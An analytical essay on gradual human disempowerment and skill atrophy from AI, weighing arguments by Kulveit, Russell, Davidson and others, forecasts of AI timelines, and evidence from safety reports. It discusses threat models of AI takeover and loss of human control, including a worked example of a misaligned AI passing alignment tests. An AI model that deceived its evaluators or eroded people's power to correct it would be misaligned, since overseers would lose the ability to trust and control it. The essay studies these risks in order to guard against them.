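*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts more emphasis on private choices. Someone may have good reason each time they ask an AI system about money, careers or relationships, yet end up unable to tell when its advice is inappropriate. The review says that this process becomes self-reinforcing past certain thresholds, but nobody has located one. The evidence is also thin for its starting example, that satellite navigation has weakened people's spatial reasoning.

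The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", who have lost the knowledge to maintain their own civilisation. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) agrees with Russell that technical fixes won't be enough and that culture must also change. But it argues that the greatest loss would be meaningful engagement with the world and with each other. A passenger could understand the engines perfectly and still have nobody who needs her. That would be a loss even if the ship never sank, so it concerns the value of thinking and caring for their own sake more than safety.

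### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence, in contrast to older scenarios in which an AI system suddenly seizes power. They argue that firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have incentives to keep people reasonably content. If AI systems do the work and generate the tax revenue, those incentives weaken, even if everyone can still reason as well as ever. People with less economic weight then find it harder to win laws that would protect their remaining influence.

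Countries that live off oil give a rough idea of whether governments listen less to citizens when they don't depend on their labour. Michael Ross found in 2001 that states relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive this kind of wealth, if the comparison holds.

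*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or angry voters could break the sequence. This is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to plan for it, since voters would be more likely to interrupt the process if someone had warned them.

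According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), humans could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any real say over where civilisation goes. The paper reserves the word "existential" for losses so extensive and permanent that they curtail humanity's future potential. Whether a loss is that serious depends mainly on whether people can still challenge decisions, change objectives and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By this standard, the town that delegates its sea-wall decision has lost little if next year's council can take the decision back.

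### The argument from an independent check

A case for planning against these outcomes can rest on five premises:

1. Someone must judge whether AI systems serve people well.
2. If only AI systems judge this, no independent check on them remains.
3. People's ability to judge it fades with disuse.
4. The fading is hard to notice or reverse.
5. The stakes are very large.

If these are true, people should keep up their ability to judge AI systems even while the systems appear to work well.

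People have to judge an AI system before relying on it, and they have to keep judging it because their needs and circumstances change. A pocket calculator doesn't need yearly re-examination because the rules of arithmetic stay the same. Good figures can't replace this judgement. If complaints about the police fall by half, somebody has to find out whether policing has improved or complaining has become harder.

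Some independent checks would remain even if AI systems did the judging. AI systems tend to share some mistakes, but two systems from rival developers won't share all of them, and Lean can verify a proof without relying on the system that produced it. AI checkers are less well placed to judge whether the results suit the people who live with them. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1927 that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Similarly, residents of the coastal town can tell that their street floods without being engineers.

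But human judges aren't automatically independent. If residents learn about the sea wall only from AI summaries, their opinions will repeat the summaries' mistakes. The chain of commentators that Forster's lecturer relied on has the same problem. If each of ten commentators passes on 95 percent of what matters in the previous account, only about 60 percent survives. People can also get used to a problem, as Forster's characters got used to the stinking bath water. So a human check requires people who look at some of the evidence directly, and records of how things used to be.

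Amended this way, the premise is only that checks on AI are weaker without such people, especially checks on whether its results are good for those who live with them.

The premise that people lose the ability to judge when they stop using it is well supported for specialist judgement but unproven for ordinary good sense. Engineers who stop assessing sea walls will probably get worse at it. There is much less evidence that people who stop doing one kind of task get worse at reasoning in general. Hardly anyone stops reasoning altogether, since people still argue with their families and decide whom to believe.

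Working with AI may also train some of the judgement that people need. A commenter on *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that it gives people practice at spotting failures, because AI makes so many. The post's author replies that this practice will fade as AI improves. That seems right for routine errors, which provide most of the practice.

Critch and Krueger's measures could reveal a decline in ability if governments used them. The OECD already tests adults' literacy and numeracy in many countries, but about a decade passes between rounds, so a decline could go on for years before anyone noticed. Such tests would also miss judgement that people still have but don't use, and influence they have lost. Christiano argues that if people are good at fixing small AI failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the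 danger of a large one.

Unused judgement is the easiest loss to reverse, since a council can start reading the reports again. Restoring lost ability takes years of training, and people who have lost influence may lack the power to change anything.

Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that, for most technologies, people can accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough, but a permanent failure can't be allowed to happen even once. If the chance of such a failure is 1 in 1,000 each year, a civilisation can expect to last about 1,000 years before it happens. Cutting the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000 extends this to about 10,000 years.

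Large stakes don't justify every precaution. Suppose that keeping enough people able to judge AI systems costs 0.1 percent of a year's economic output and lowers the chance of permanently losing control that year by 0.01 percentage points. The spending is worthwhile if losing control would be at least as bad as losing ten years' output, which it surely would be. But nobody knows whether the reduction would be 0.01 points, a hundred times more or zero. The argument makes a good case for cheap precautions, such as keeping groups of trained examiners in several countries, but doesn't show that everyone should go without AI's help.

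### If the AI is general and well aligned

*Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy* warns that a society running its power grids and supply chains with AI will be fragile if human operators can't manage a crisis. One commenter questions this, arguing that if AI becomes truly general, it will have the skills to avert the crisis and humans won't need them.

This is correct as a point about skill. If an AI system can restart a power grid faster and more safely than any engineer, it matters little that engineers get rusty, as long as the system or an equally good backup is still running. The post concedes part of the point, but argues that people should still label the data used for AI safety because they are more creative than models and have more to lose. Having more to lose is a better reason than creativity, which is a poor one now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians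 had failed to prove for decades.

The objection also assumes that the AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what it should, and somebody has to establish that. Suppose people are 95 percent sure that a system is aligned, and a misaligned one would still pass their test 90 percent of the time. After a pass, they should still give it about a 4.5 percent chance of being misaligned. If skilled examiners could design a test that a misaligned system would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass would lower that chance to about 0.5 percent. The examiners are useful here even if the system is better than they are at everything it does. AI systems could help design the test, but people would need some reason to trust those systems.

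If people did obtain strong evidence of alignment, the objection would largely stand for emergencies. They would still have to ask whom the AI was aligned with. Rob Wiblin raised a version of this question in a podcast interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, when he asked whether humans wouldn't also receive the income if they owned all the AI systems. Duvenaud thinks that even a personal AI perfectly aligned with its owner doesn't prevent competition from eroding human influence. For example, if two shipping firms had AI systems that did exactly what their owners wanted, the owner who stopped to think about each decision would lose contracts to the one who didn't, and eventually neither would stop to think.

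In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it and helps them do so, which would make lost influence easier to reverse. But people would still need to recognise when to correct it, and the shipping firm whose owner made frequent corrections would still be slower than its rival.

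### Why keep poor judges?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues against assuming that handing decisions to AI is bad. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI could do better on all three counts. Aligned AI might even increase people's effective control by helping them handle problems they can't manage now. He therefore thinks that refusing to hand decisions to AI could be "a grave mistake".

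Much of this is convincing. Governments start wars that nearly everyone regrets, and a council that rejects good advice about its sea wall may cause people to drown. Anyone who defends human reasoning has to count those deaths as well as the harm AI might do. But Davidson's argument is about who should make decisions. A council could follow the AI's advice almost every time and still keep the power to dismiss it, just as voters can dismiss a government that knows more than they do. Poor judges are also better at some questions than others. People who couldn't design a tax system, for example, can tell when they can no longer pay for food.

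Davidson also suggests that people may be able to deal with gradual disempowerment as problems arise, whereas they might recognise a sudden takeover too late. This is plausible for early problems, when voters, courts and workers still have leverage, but less so as they lose it. It also assumes that people will recognise the problems as they arise. The suggestion therefore supports acting early, which people can do only if they have been watching for problems.

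Another defence of handing decisions to automated systems is that doing so can be rational for an individual. If a system can choose a pension for Maria better than she can, it is rational for her to defer to it, for the reasons Hardwig gave about experts. But she needs evidence that it is better, and that evidence usually comes from people who did not simply defer, such as someone who compared its recommendations with what happened to savers or noticed that it favoured certain funds. If everyone defers, fewer people produce that evidence. The defence therefore works for Maria but not for everyone at once, unless the results are so easy to measure that hardly anyone needs skill to assess them.

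People might also knowingly choose such a world. Suppose that, after a long and honest debate, a country's citizens vote to let AI systems make nearly all public decisions because they would rather spend their time on music and their children. Outsiders who call this a catastrophe may only be expressing their own enjoyment of politics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests count, requires a value judgement. Someone who gave AI systems' interests as much weight as human ones might not see the systems' growing power as a loss.

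This objection stands if the country can change its mind. To keep that option, its citizens would need to vote again from time to time, keep enough people who understand the alternative, and be sure that the AI systems would obey the result. A permanent choice is harder to defend. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that would justify it. A generation that gave up control for good would also be choosing for later generations, who had no vote. If every country made the same choice, people would have no country that chose differently to compare theirs with.

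### Which loss would come first

If AI improves quickly, people could lose influence long before they lose ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has been moving its predicted dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines only slightly in August 2026. By its November update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially.

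Others expect it to take longer. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The difference matters because professions change slowly. In the profession with 1,000 senior members, 40 retire each year. If no newcomer learned the skill after the end of 2026, 960 of the original members would remain at the end of 2027, but only 440 at the end of 2040. Those who remained might be out of practice, but experienced people seem to keep much of what they know for a year or two.

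If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, most of the people who learned to reason about their work without AI would still be around when AI overtook them. The danger would be that nobody used that ability or that it made no difference. The most urgent precautions would concern who has the authority to stop or inspect an AI system, and whether a government can reverse a decision after the systems that made it have become essential. Training a new generation of experts would come too late to affect the transition, though it could help people recover afterwards.

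On Erdil's median estimate, atrophy and never-skilling would have about fourteen years to take effect. A hospital or a ministry could lose most of the people who can judge without AI to retirement while their judgment was still needed alongside AI. Keeping up apprenticeships and testing people regularly without AI would then matter much more.

These dates are for what AI can do, and institutions may take much longer to let AI do it. If the law required human judges, a court could keep using them for decades after AI wrote better judgments. People can also give up judging something before AI is any good at it, as the Turkish students did when they copied answers from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Under either forecast, it would be unsafe to look at only one kind of loss, and it would be useful to give people a clear right to overrule AI systems and to test now and then whether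 they use it well.

### What would raise or lower concern

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most prominent review of the evidence, and it is cautious. It treats autonomy as a combination of authenticity, which is having values of one's own, and agency, which is the freedom and ability to act on them. Competence supports both, because people must understand their options to endorse a choice or carry it out. Loss of autonomy therefore covers more than skill atrophy, since a person can lose autonomy through manipulation or emotional dependence on a chatbot while her reasoning skills stay intact.

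The report bases its claims about skill loss partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result remains unconfirmed. The report says the decline was about 6 percent, but it was 6 percentage points, a relative decline of about a fifth. The report also cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking.

That study, by Michael Gerlich, is probably the source of the −0.75 correlation that people sometimes quote for AI use and critical thinking. Gerlich found that correlation between cognitive offloading and critical thinking, while the one for AI use was −0.68. Both are strong, but they come from questionnaires that people answered at a single time, so they can't show that anyone's reasoning declined. People who already disliked hard thinking may have turned to AI more often.

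The report has somewhat better evidence on unused judgement. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. People with a favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections. The experiment covered only one small task, but it shows that slight inconvenience can deter people from correcting an AI's mistakes.

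The report describes wider social effects as "highly speculative". Some researchers argue that worse decision-making would weaken oversight of AI, or that individual losses could build up until they crossed a threshold for society. The report says nobody yet has the methods to detect or measure such combined effects. Researchers also have little access to records of how people use AI, and few studies have followed users for long. The report's suggestions include testing employees periodically and running "reliance drills", which check whether people depend on AI too much. It warns that making people work without AI could deprive them of its benefits.

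The evidence doesn't show that a world without human reasoning is coming, but few researchers have looked, so it doesn't rule one out either. The most useful evidence about lost ability would come from testing the same large group of adults every year or two, without AI, on unfamiliar arguments and claims. Concern should rise if heavy AI users declined faster than similar people who used it little, and rise further if they didn't notice the decline. It should fall if scores held steady over five or ten years, or if people who had learned with AI tutors reasoned better without AI.

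Unused judgement is easier to study, because an organisation can record what its staff would decide before showing them the AI's recommendation. Suppose a planning office does this for 500 applications and later reviews the cases where its staff and the AI disagreed. If staff dropped their own view nearly every time, including when it was right, their judgement is no longer a check on the AI. If they dropped it mostly when it was wrong, the office is using AI well, even if it follows the recommendation 95 percent of the time.

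Human influence can be measured by whether people's decisions take effect. If a parliament orders an AI system out of a public service, the test is whether the system is removed, how long that takes and how much it costs. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for an index that would track how much agency people are losing. It would have to count attempts that people never made because they expected to fail. If withdrawing AI systems became more expensive, that would be a bad sign even if the systems' work was excellent. A few governments that successfully withdrew a system and then chose to bring it back would be better evidence of human control than any number that had never tried to withdraw one.
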